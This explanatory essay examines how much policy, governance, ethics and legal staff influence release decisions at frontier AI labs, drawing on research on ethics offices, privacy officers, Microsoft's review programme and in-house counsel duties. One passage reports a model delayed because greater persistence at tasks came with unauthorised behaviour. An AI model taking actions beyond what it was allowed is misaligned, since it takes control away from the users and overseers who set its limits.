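# How much policy and governance teams influence release decisions at frontier AI labs

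## What policy and governance teams do, and how to tell whether they matter

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each regularly faces release decisions about whether to make a new model or feature available, when, to whom and with what limits. Besides researchers and engineers, the labs employ lawyers, biosecurity specialists, former officials and others with "policy" or "governance" in their job titles. Some write the rules that users must follow, some run the internal procedures for judging whether a model is fit to launch, and some spend most of their time with legislators.

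People disagree about whether this work changes what the labs release. Some see it as a working check on commercial pressure, while others think companies with enormous computing bills employ policy staff mainly to keep regulators friendly. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because "policy" and "governance" cover several quite different jobs and partly because the disputes that become public are unrepresentative.

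### The jobs behind the words

| Team | What it produces | Usual line of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy (also called global affairs or government relations) | Positions on bills, replies to regulators, briefings for officials | A head of policy or global affairs, then the chief executive |
| Policy research | Studies of AI's effects on society and of ways to govern it | A policy or research head |
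| Product policy | Usage rules, access criteria, enforcement standards, launch advice | A product, safety or operations executive |
| Governance | The safety framework (published rules linking a model's abilities to required safeguards) and the reports written under it | A safety executive or a designated officer |
| Legal | Advice on legal duties, clearance of launches, compliance work | The general counsel |
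| Technical safety | Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and the safeguards against them | A head of safety or research |

Labs publish few organisation charts, so the right-hand column is a rule of thumb.

Among staff with "policy" in their titles, those in product policy tend to work closest to a launch. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* gives a fair picture of the work. The manager assesses biology-related capabilities and product launches, turns misuse risks into product requirements, and helps design the vetting of institutions that want the more capable biological systems. Vetting directly affects the terms of a release because it determines who gets the model. The manager advises, evaluates, recommends and makes decisions jointly with others, but the role does not include sign-off, an approval required before a launch can proceed.

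A job with "policy" in its title may not be in a policy team. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* also advertises a "model policy" role, but places it in Safety Systems, the company's main technical safety organisation. The model policy team sets norms for how models behave in areas such as mental health and catastrophic risk, and defines the criteria for evaluating them. Policy researchers are usually less directly involved in launches, but the first, "beta" version of OpenAI's safety framework named Policy Research among the teams that its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, would call on to recommend safeguards.

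Governance staff keep a lab's safety processes running. Anthropic has advertised for a "pragmatic generalist" to help carry out and improve its safety framework, including by maintaining plans for better security, alignment and safeguards. At OpenAI, governance work overlaps closely with technical safety. A company spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) described one manager as "functionally heading up all of the governance work" and said her tasks included judging which safeguards were necessary.

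Lawyers have a strong formal role, even though they work at a distance from the research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, puts the company's legal function in charge of the update process. The list of people who may propose changes includes the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness. It doesn't include anyone from global affairs or product policy by title, though "executive leadership" could cover a head of global affairs.

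Technical safety staff are most often confused with the teams above. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI's head of preparedness builds threat models, tests models' abilities, sets risk thresholds and determines when a release needs extra restrictions. The results feed directly into release decisions. News stories that credit "the safety team" with holding back a model usually mean people in these technical roles, and their success is not evidence that the product policy or public policy team has influence.

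Executives normally make the release decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant deployment decisions.

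That officer is the clearest case of a governance post with sign-off. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that only Anthropic documented such a position in detail. Even in Anthropic's case, they could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people making them. They also found it unclear across the twelve companies who had the final decision or a veto.

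### Influence as a difference

A policy or governance team's influence on a release is the difference between the decision the company made and the one it would have made without the team. The team's place on the organisation chart does not settle how large that difference is. An officer who must approve every launch may approve them all, and the chief executive may listen to an adviser with no formal power.

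Suppose a lab plans to launch a model to everyone on 1 June. The product policy team objects that the usage rules are not ready, and the lab launches the model on 15 June to selected customers only. The product team had already planned a one-week delay because the billing system was broken, so without the objection the model would have gone to everyone on 8 June. The policy team's influence is therefore the seven days from 8 to 15 June, plus the restriction to selected customers. Comparing the outcome with the original plan would wrongly credit the team with the full two-week delay.

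The restriction needs the same check. If the lab lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone in June anyway, the team gets credit only for the seven days.

The test is harder to apply when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the policy team and a government request the same restriction in the same week, and the lab would have agreed to either request alone. Removing just one request wouldn't change the decision, so applying the test mechanically gives both the team and the government zero influence, which is plainly wrong about the pair. It is more sensible to say that they jointly caused the restriction, without assigning either a separate share.

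In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). An outsider who saw only a narrow launch might easily have credited someone inside the company for the restriction.

When staff object to a release, the lab may stop it, delay it, limit it (by narrowing who gets the model or what the model will do), or leave it unchanged. A single launch can be both delayed and limited, as in the hypothetical. A stop can look like a delay for months, until the lab either releases the model or moves on to the next one. An unchanged launch may mean that staff objected and lost, or that they saw nothing wrong with it.

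### Why the public record misleads

Successful objections tend to leave no trace. A policy manager points out a problem, an engineer fixes it, and the launch goes ahead.

Some of these episodes surface by accident. One came out under oath only because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over the company's turn towards profit. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video at the 2026 jury trial. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the legal team saw no need for a new model to go before the deployment safety board, an internal review body. She said the general counsel's account differed, so she sent the model to the board. If her testimony is right, an executive kept a review in place because of what a lawyer told her.

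Fights, by contrast, become news, because people who lost sometimes talk to journalists when their confidentiality terms allow it, while people who got their way have little reason to.

Counting only public disputes can make staff seem to lose far more often than they do. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that staff at a lab raise 20 objections in a year. The lab settles 15 of them privately by making a change. The other five become public, and the staff lose four of those. Someone relying on news reports would calculate a loss rate of 80%, but the rate across all 20 objections is 20%.

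The full list is flawed too. It counts a reworded warning and a postponed launch as equal victories, so a team could win 15 small changes and lose on all four important ones. It also leaves out objections that staff never raise. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) gives reason to think there are some. It draws on interviews with 26 people working on AI ethics at eight technology companies in 2023. One of them, having learned that product teams thought about ethics only at the very end of development, concentrated on fixes that would still fit at that stage and spent less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. The interviewees were mostly engineers, product managers and researchers at business-software and social media firms, and the study did not seek out legal or policy teams, so the finding applies to frontier labs only by analogy. But staff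 at those labs could plausibly have the same incentive to avoid objections they expect to lose. Suppose staff at the invented lab held back another 20 objections because refusal seemed certain, and they were right. Then 24 of 40 objections would have failed, or 60%.

Expectations can also increase the staff's influence. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams at companies with an established ethics review knew it was coming and had to think about possible harms beforehand. If a team therefore fixes a problem before the review, nobody objects to it and the review itself changes nothing. The reviewers have still influenced the product, but counting objections, public or private, would miss that influence.

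Companies publicize their restraint. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns raised by its researchers. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of new pressure on the industry over abuse of its models. The timing does not make the concern any less real, but companies are more likely to issue a press statement about a delay that makes them look responsible than about one caused by a broken billing system. A tally of announced delays will therefore overstate how often caution was the reason.

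These distortions can make the staff seem to win either more or less often than they do, so no simple adjustment up or down will correct for them.

### Weighing the evidence

How much weight a claim deserves also depends on its source. Sworn testimony deserves the most by default, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side gets to ask questions. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, in the Musk case. OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own company. Few interviews with journalists produce concessions of that kind.

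Testimony is still one person's memory, given in a dispute. Altman also testified, and the jury sided with him, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but a verdict does not settle what was said in each disputed conversation. Some claims made in court are not testimony at all. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and asked an expert witness to assume this was true. Piedmont Exedra explained that the witness's job was to give an opinion on what such facts would mean if they were proved. If Murati was speaking of the same model, her sworn account contradicts the lawyer's claim and should be preferred to it.

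Company documents come next, and their reliability varies. The best are messages written at the time, before anyone could revise the story. The trial produced some, including a 2023 text in which Murati told Altman "Sam this is very bad", quoted by Fortune (2026), though that exchange concerned his brief removal as chief executive, not a release. Published frameworks are good evidence of who formally holds power but weak evidence of what happened in a particular case. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice, a gap that organisation scholars call decoupling. California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies some reason either to follow their frameworks or to commit to less in them.

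Press reports are weaker evidence than documents, and those with unnamed sources are weaker than those with named ones, because a name helps readers judge what the speaker could have known and stood to gain. Without names, it is harder to judge who is right when a company disputes a story. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) presents both versions. An outsider cannot confidently choose between them and should report the disagreement.

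Participants' unsworn accounts come last. These include blog posts, interviews, farewell messages and a company's statements about itself. They are often the only source on motive, but they come from people with a reputation to protect. A less obvious weakness is that participants may not know how much they mattered. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, 12 of the 26 interviewees said they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. Even when a product changed after the ethics staff stepped in, it was hard to tell what harm they had averted.

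The order is only a starting point. A detailed first-hand account with emails attached beats a vague answer on the witness stand.

Four questions help assess any reported case. Who objected, and from which team? Could they only advise, or did the launch need their sign-off? Was the release stopped, delayed, limited or unchanged? What else could explain the outcome, such as a shortage of computing capacity, a government request or a product that was not ready?

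The GPT-6.1 Astra case answers some of these questions better than others. Researchers raised the objections and the head of safety systems gave the public explanation, so the influence came from technical safety staff. The announcement did not make clear whether those researchers could have blocked the launch on their own. The announced outcome was a delay, which also has a possible commercial explanation. Jain's statement said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, a gain that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Customers also dislike unauthorised behaviour, so a product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held the model back for the same reason.

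## Corporate ethics offices and the limits of advice

Many policy staff at frontier labs can advise on a launch but cannot stop one. Other companies have employed people in that position for decades. The oldest example is the corporate ethics office, which runs the code of conduct, training, misconduct reporting lines and investigations. AI ethics teams, which large technology companies began to set up around 2018, are more like a lab's product policy team because they try to change products as well as colleagues' behaviour. Researchers have studied both, along with the privacy officers who came after ethics offices and before AI ethics teams.

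### Why companies built ethics offices

American defence contractors opened some of the first ethics offices in the 1980s, after billing scandals. General Dynamics set one up in 1985 under pressure from the US Navy. The idea spread far beyond defence after November 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines for punishing organisations took effect.

Under the guidelines, an ethics programme could reduce a company's criminal fine. A judge starts with a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence, or the money gained or lost through it. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at five points, rises for aggravating facts such as the involvement of senior managers, and falls by three if the company had an effective programme to prevent and detect violations. The score determines the range of multipliers for the base fine, which is 1 to 2 for a score of five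 and 0.4 to 0.8 for a score of two. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, a company would face $10 million to $20 million without a programme and $4 million to $8 million with one.

In a thirty-year review published in 2022, the Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of nearly 5,000 sentenced organisations had received the discount. Most of those sentenced had no programme at all. The count understates the incentive, though, because prosecutors also consider a company's programme when they decide whether to bring charges, and a company they don't charge is never sentenced.

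Companies had an incentive to have a programme that would look effective to a prosecutor or judge after something had gone wrong. The guidelines listed what to look for, including written standards, a senior person in charge, training, monitoring and a way to report misconduct. A company could have all of these and still give its ethics officer no say over any product.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Having the structure brings legitimacy and resources, but following it to the letter can get in the way of the work. Organisations resolve this conflict by decoupling, which means they keep the structure, let staff carry on much as before, and avoid checking closely whether the work matches it. This doesn't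 require anyone to lie. Ahlawat and colleagues, summarising this research, note that even insiders may believe the organisation has changed when nobody keeps proper account of outcomes.

Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran looked for decoupling in surveys of the largest US companies in the 1990s. *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990's* (1999) found that ethics policies were very common, but the offices, training and follow-up behind them varied widely. *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999) examined what separates symbolic programmes from the rest. A written code is easier to keep apart from daily business than a performance review that counts a manager's ethical conduct. Outside pressure tended to produce codes and similar practices, whereas practices that affected daily decisions depended on top managers' commitment.

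Treviño, Weaver and two colleagues surveyed about 10,000 employees at six large companies. Ethics programmes did better where employees thought that leaders took ethics seriously and that the company followed up on reports, and worse where employees thought the programme existed to protect top management from blame.

These are correlations in survey answers, and committed executives may run better companies in many other ways. Still, the results suggest that an ethics office gets most of its power from the executives above it.

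### How an adviser tries to change a launch

Someone with no authority over a product has to find out about a launch, raise a concern, persuade the product team and, if that fails, appeal to a senior sponsor. Interviews with AI ethics staff show how each step goes wrong.

Finding out about upcoming launches takes more effort than it should. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues about working on a team that had engineers, designers and product managers but no product of its own, and was supposed to find products to work on. Many interviewees relied on friendly contacts for news of launches, and one product manager said other teams sometimes kept release dates to themselves. Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found that frequent reorganisations cut ethics staff off from the people and knowledge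 they depended on.

Raising a concern requires evidence, which the product team often controls. One of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described product teams that didn't give ethics staff test access matching what users would get, so the staff had to write their own scripts to scrape the data. Even good evidence may carry little weight if it isn't numerical. Ali and colleagues found that ethical harms are hard to quantify in companies that reward people for moving a metric. They also found that people who spoke up took on considerable personal risk, especially if they were from marginalised backgrounds.

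Ethics staff who rely on persuasion also have to contend with launch dates. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist whose team had three months to work on a major product recalled the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff generally had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts anyone's plans, but fixing it may require removing a feature or delaying the launch by a month.

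The result can be a compromise. In one case from the same study, ethics staff wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused to change a capability it considered exciting and easy to sell, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers' ethical decisions about generative AI, disputes researchers' frequent description of product managers as gatekeepers who control most day-to-day decisions. If the study is right, an ethics adviser may spend weeks persuading a product manager who also needs permission to act.

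The remaining source of influence is a senior sponsor. Executives who cared about ethics helped push changes through against the wishes of product leaders, according to several people in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues. But sponsors leave, lose interest or run short of money, and several of the interviewees had lost their jobs in layoffs. Microsoft closed one of its ethics teams in 2023, and according to press accounts that year, Google launched its Bard chatbot despite reviewers' warnings.

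Failures at each step compound. Suppose ten planned launches each have a serious problem. The ethics team hears of eight in time and gets enough access to document the problem in six. It persuades four of those product teams, and a sponsor overrules one of the two that refused. Each step worked at least half the time, but five of the ten products still launch with the problem.

### The arguments that get through

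Ahlawat and colleagues found that regulation was the most effective argument for getting product teams to change what they did. Ethics staff who could cite a current or expected law could point to a specific regulator and a possible penalty instead of a speculative harm. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

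Ethics staff could also get problems fixed by appealing to product quality, since a chatbot that invents facts or insults customers is a bad product by the product team's own standards. Some did this as a tactic, and others sincerely thought ethics and quality were much the same thing. Public crises gave ethics staff a third opening. Product teams allowed them unusual freedom during elections or after bad press, and some of the emergency fixes grew into lasting projects.

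The researchers call the ethics work that is left after these arguments "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company is willing to ship. It is work that a regulator may demand, that improves the product for many users, or that stops a scandal. Little ethics work survives without one of those reasons. One product manager said that if a fairness fix carried no legal risk in the near future and clearly hurt the product, there was virtually no way to get it done.

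When the legal argument succeeds, it can also narrow a team's work. One interviewee had worked on making systems more transparent and explainable until the team moved to compliance, and felt the work now served the company more than its users. Another wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team thought it accounted for too little of its traffic to be worth the effort.

Legal and commercial arguments work best, but they also make a team's own contribution hardest to show. The law might have forced the change anyway, and a product manager might have fixed an insulting chatbot unprompted. A costly change with no legal or commercial reason behind it would be much better evidence, but the interviews contain few such changes.

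More recent research describes a profession that has become more established but still gets low priority. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. Studies from before 2023 often described lone enthusiasts improvising, while later ones describe dedicated posts, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. In one study, 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the latest, reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Managers tended to push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

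Deng and colleagues also found that regulation was a strong argument for more resources, especially in companies whose legal departments already had standing. Visible demand from customers helped too. Several of the studies warned that promoting ethics as good for profits encourages superficial work.

The evidence is weak because it consists mostly of what practitioners say about their own jobs. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they are part of the industry they describe, although their main finding is not favorable to it.

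### What happened to privacy officers

Corporate privacy offices developed in the same way earlier. From the late 1990s, companies appointed chief privacy officers, gave them staff and let them review products. Two groups of legal scholars studied the results and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine leading chief privacy officers in the United States for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The officers described a job that went well beyond legal compliance. They tried to meet customers' expectations, had access to senior executives and placed privacy specialists inside business units. Bamberger and Mulligan argued that this was partly because American law was vague. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining them in advance, so companies needed someone senior to judge what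 the regulator and the public would tolerate. In a 2015 book that added four European countries, they argued that detailed rules could instead reduce the privacy officer's job to filling in forms.

Ari Waldman thought this account paid too little attention to employees below the privacy leaders. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and others who build products, and found that the leaders' ambitions often had not reached them. His later book *Industry Unbound* (2021) argues that companies limit privacy staff's contact with product design and keep them busy with assessments and paperwork. The staff may care deeply about privacy, but their work makes data collection look lawful.

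Waldman also sees vague laws as a danger. European data protection law, for instance, allows a company to process personal data for its "legitimate interests", and company professionals are the first to decide what that covers. In his account, regulators and courts then start to treat the company's own procedures as proof that it complied, so the privacy office has helped write the standard used to judge the company. Ahlawat and colleagues apply this account to AI.

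Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers asked. Senior officers can describe their access and their plans, while engineers can say whether anyone from the privacy team was present when they designed a feature. Both accounts could be true of the same company. There is good evidence from Bamberger and Mulligan that specialists without a product of their own can win rank, budget and the chief executive's attention, but also from Waldman that this does not guarantee a different product. Neither study could compare a product with the version the company would have built without a privacy officer.

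### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has given an ethics function more formal power than most companies have. Its Office of Responsible AI, a governance team, runs the Sensitive Uses programme, which was set up in 2017. The programme reviews AI projects that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

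The rules fix several steps that fail elsewhere. Employees must report projects that meet the criteria, so reviewers do not rely on word of mouth to learn of them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 says the team responds with mitigation requirements as well as guidance. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that these requirements often go beyond the company's general AI rules. The office also writes rules of its own. In its filing under the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international disclosure scheme, Microsoft says the office defines "restricted uses", which limit what staff may develop or deploy.

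The programme also has senior sponsors. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council that oversees it. This fits the finding of Weaver and colleagues about top managers, and it means the reviewers' power still depends on executives who can withdraw it. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* explains that the senior leadership team makes the decision in novel, high-impact cases.

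The caseload has grown quickly. Microsoft's first report counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 1,900 by June 2026, including more than 450 in the preceding twelve months. More than 30% of those recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. In the same period, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a broader release process.

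Those figures measure activity. A team that approved all 450 projects unchanged and a team that refused 100 of them would both report 450 reviews. The number could grow because the programme has become stronger or because Microsoft is building more AI. To judge influence, an outsider would need to know how many projects the team refused, delayed or changed, and how much those changes cost.

Individual cases are more informative, and the clearest is a law enforcement agency's request to Microsoft for face recognition to check drivers at traffic stops and identify prisoners inside a prison. An employee submitted both uses for review, and they reached a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics. The group decided that the company would not support the traffic-stop use, because the technology made too many mistakes in uncontrolled settings and could lead to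 wrongful arrests. It allowed a trial inside the prison on the condition that there was human control and staff training. According to Microsoft, the agency then dropped the traffic-stop idea.

Here the reviewers turned down part of what a paying customer wanted, which looks like real influence. However, the story comes from the company's own training material, which does not name the customer. The general claim has some outside support. In April 2019, Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* reported that the company had rejected sales on those grounds, though a spokesman would not identify the customers. Smith was publicly asking for regulation of face recognition at the time, so the refusals also supported his political case. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported the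 company's further claim that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications.

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would limit access to face recognition services it was already selling and remove tools that inferred sensitive attributes from a face, to comply with a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. The services' commercial users included Uber, which used them to check that drivers matched their accounts (Fortune, 2022). Removing a working feature is a bigger concession than rewording a warning, so this is stronger evidence of the ethics office's power than any count of reviews. But face recognition had been under public attack for years, and executives worried about the company's reputation might have cut the same tools without an internal standard.

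Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team reviewed a major consumer product, Copilot Voice, a spoken version of the company's chatbot, before it launched in October 2024. The team coordinated adversarial testing by people inside and outside the company. One risk was that the system might imitate a real person's voice, so the product team added a mechanism to block any output that strayed too far from the approved voices. The launch went ahead with limits. It is uncertain how much credit the reviewers deserve, because a competent product team might have copied the safeguard from OpenAI without being told to. Copilot Voice used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI had described a similar safeguard in its safety report on the model in August 2024.

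An ethics office can therefore acquire real power, at least over individual sales and launch conditions. Microsoft's reviewers receive compulsory referrals, can impose requirements and, by the company's account, have sometimes advised teams not to proceed. None of these cases shows an ethics office holding back a flagship product that senior executives wanted to ship. A company of Microsoft's size can easily afford to refuse one police contract, but delaying its main AI product would be expensive.

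### What to expect at frontier labs

If labs resemble these companies, product policy staff who can only advise would probably win most often on changes that cost little and can be made late in development, such as usage rules, filters, warnings and restrictions on a small group of customers. They would probably rarely change a launch date or remove a feature the company hopes to sell, unless a law, a large customer, a scandal or a senior executive supported their case.

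Formal commitments will probably spread faster than the practices behind them, because governments and the public can see whether a lab has a safety framework but cannot easily see whether a governance manager's objection changed anything. The work of Weaver and colleagues suggests that outside pressure will lead labs to write a framework, but that its effect on daily decisions will depend on the chief executive. Governance staff could then lose much of their influence after a change of leadership, even if every published rule stays the same.

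New laws will probably give these staff more influence but narrow what they work on. California penalizes labs for breaking their published frameworks, which gives governance teams the kind of argument that Ahlawat and colleagues found most effective. That argument applies only to what a framework covers, so other harms would be as hard to raise as before.

The comparison has limits. Most of the AI ethics staff in these studies worked on fairness, transparency or content at companies with many products, where any one launch mattered little to the chief executive. A frontier lab makes a few very large releases, and its executives follow each one closely. That could help an adviser reach them sooner, but it also makes saying no more consequential. Labs also have technical safety teams that produce numerical test results. A product policy manager who can cite a failed test has the measurable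 evidence that ethics staff elsewhere often lacked, though the technical safety team then deserves part of the credit.

A major launch delayed because product policy or governance staff objected would be strong evidence against these predictions, if no legal duty, government request, technical fault or commercial reason also favored the delay.

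## In-house counsel, legal clearance and the duty to report upward

An ethics adviser's objection to a launch is an opinion that executives can weigh against the revenue. In-house counsel, the lawyers a company employs, can put executives in a more awkward position, because once a lawyer has told an executive that a plan breaks the law, the executive can no longer claim not to have known.

### Why a lawyer's "no" is different

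In an interview for Nelson and Nielsen's *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (2000), a chemical company's head of legal affairs said he couldn't forbid his colleagues to do anything. He could tell them that they were breaking the law, might go to prison and would have no defence, because a lawyer had warned them. His power came from courts and prosecutors, so he would have had much less power over a plan that was unwise but legal.

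Lawyers also answer to the state, which can suspend or disbar them for helping a client commit fraud. Their employer cannot waive this rule. Product policy managers who go along with a bad launch do not face the same risk, because their job does not require a licence.

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a company lawyer represents the organisation, which acts through its authorised directors, officers and employees. The chief executive is therefore not the client, and if they want something that would expose the company to serious legal harm, the lawyer owes loyalty to the company. This is easy to forget when executives set the lawyer's pay and give the daily instructions. Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, calls the habit of treating senior managers as the client the "Managerialist Fallacy".

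Attorney-client privilege gives lawyers another advantage. It lets a company withhold confidential requests for legal advice, and the answers, from a court, so employees can describe a problem to a lawyer with less fear that their words will become evidence. When customers sued General Motors over a defective ignition switch, a federal judge allowed the company to withhold notes of its investigators' interviews with staff. The interviewers had told employees that the conversations were confidential and would help the company get legal advice, according to Courthouse News.

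Attorney-client privilege also hides counsel's influence from outsiders. The privilege belongs to the company, so a lawyer who talked executives out of a launch normally cannot tell anyone. Disputes like the one over what OpenAI's lawyers said about a safety review seldom become public.

### Reporting up the ladder

Rule 1.13 sets out what company lawyers must do when they discover that a colleague is breaking the law, or plans to, in a matter connected with the lawyers' work. The duty applies only if the company would share the blame, or is itself the victim, and if the violation is likely to injure the company substantially. The lawyer must also know about the violation, which is a high bar that suspicion alone doesn't meet, according to a commentary quoted in *Up the Ladder or Out the Door*.

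When these conditions hold, the lawyer must do what the company's interests reasonably require, which normally means taking the matter to someone more senior. If the matter is serious enough, the lawyer must take it to the company's highest authority, which is ordinarily the board of directors, according to the D.C. Bar's comments on the rule.

If the board does nothing about a clear violation that is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury, the model rule allows but does not require the lawyer to disclose confidential information outside the company, and only as much as is necessary to prevent that injury. Lawyers hired to investigate or defend the alleged violation don't have this option. Because the rule requires harm to the company, it wouldn't cover a launch that endangered the public but was likely to do the company little harm. A separate model rule on confidentiality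 permits disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious bodily harm.

A company can fire a lawyer for reporting upward, but the lawyer must then take whatever steps seem reasonably necessary to make sure the board learns of the dismissal.

The American Bar Association writes only a model rule, which each state adopts with changes. California's version matters most for frontier labs because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Risk Management New Reporting Up Requirements for Attorneys Representing Organizations* explains that the state used to permit reporting upward and now requires it. But California left out the model rule's permission to report outside the company. A lawyer whose board refuses to act can resign, and can break confidence only in narrow circumstances, chiefly to prevent a crime likely to kill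 or seriously injure someone.

Lawyers for companies that sell securities to the public have a second set of duties. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 307 ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write minimum standards for lawyers who practise before it on a company's behalf. The SEC set out those standards in *Part 205* (2003).

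Part 205 requires a lawyer to report a possible violation on weaker evidence than Rule 1.13 does. The lawyer needs only credible evidence from which a prudent and competent lawyer could not reasonably avoid concluding that a material violation was likely. The violation must be of securities law, fiduciary duty (directors' and officers' duty to act in the company's interest) or a similar legal obligation.

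The lawyer first reports to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then investigate and tell the lawyer the outcome. Unless the investigation finds no violation, the chief legal officer must also take reasonable steps to make the company respond properly. If no appropriate response comes within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the directors. The SEC's *Final Rule* lets the lawyer choose the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that reporting to the executives would be futile may go straight to the directors.

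If the directors also fail to act, the lawyer may inform the SEC without the company's consent, for instance to prevent a violation likely to do substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. The SEC proposed a stronger "noisy withdrawal" rule, which would have required some lawyers to resign and tell the SEC that they had done so for professional reasons, but never adopted it.

Part 205 affects the release of an AI model only indirectly. If executives at Google or Meta lied to investors about a model's safety, a company lawyer with evidence of the lie could have a duty to report it. A dangerous launch would probably not violate securities law if the company described it honestly.

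Both sets of rules let lawyers raise concerns above the chief executive without finding a sympathetic sponsor, which ethics advisers usually need, but neither gives lawyers a veto.

### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Few in-house lawyers seem to take concerns over management's head. Nelson and Nielsen analysed mid-1990s interviews with 42 in-house lawyers at 22 large corporations around San Francisco, Chicago and New York, and with 12 non-lawyer managers at one financial company. Almost every lawyer could imagine going over management's head to stop a deal, but few could recall having done it.

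The researchers sorted the lawyers into three roles according to how they described their work:

- "Cops" (17%) gave only legal advice, monitored compliance and were prepared to refuse.
- "Counsel" (50%) were mainly legal advisers but also offered views on business and ethics.
- "Entrepreneurs" (33%) took part in business decisions and promoted the legal department to managers as a help in reaching their goals. One, the general counsel of a holding company, was most animated about the size of his deals and expected to run the company one day.

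The percentages are rough, because "counsel" included anyone who didn't clearly fit another role, and the same lawyer could be a "cop" at one time and an "entrepreneur" at another.

Managers can stop consulting a lawyer who refuses too often. Several of the 42 lawyers described managers who shopped around the legal department for the most lenient opinion, and one said that managers who saw lawyers as cops would "operate in the dark" without them. In one lawyer's company, "it's a no-no to say no." Thirteen of the 42 admitted that the need to promote their department affected how they gave legal advice.

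Half of the lawyers said that managers usually had the final say on whether to take a legal risk, but seniority made a large difference. Ten of the 11 lawyers in top management said they made that decision themselves, compared with 35% of the others. At a frontier lab, then, it matters whether the general counsel is one of the executives who decide on launches, and whether a product team can choose the lawyer who clears its work.

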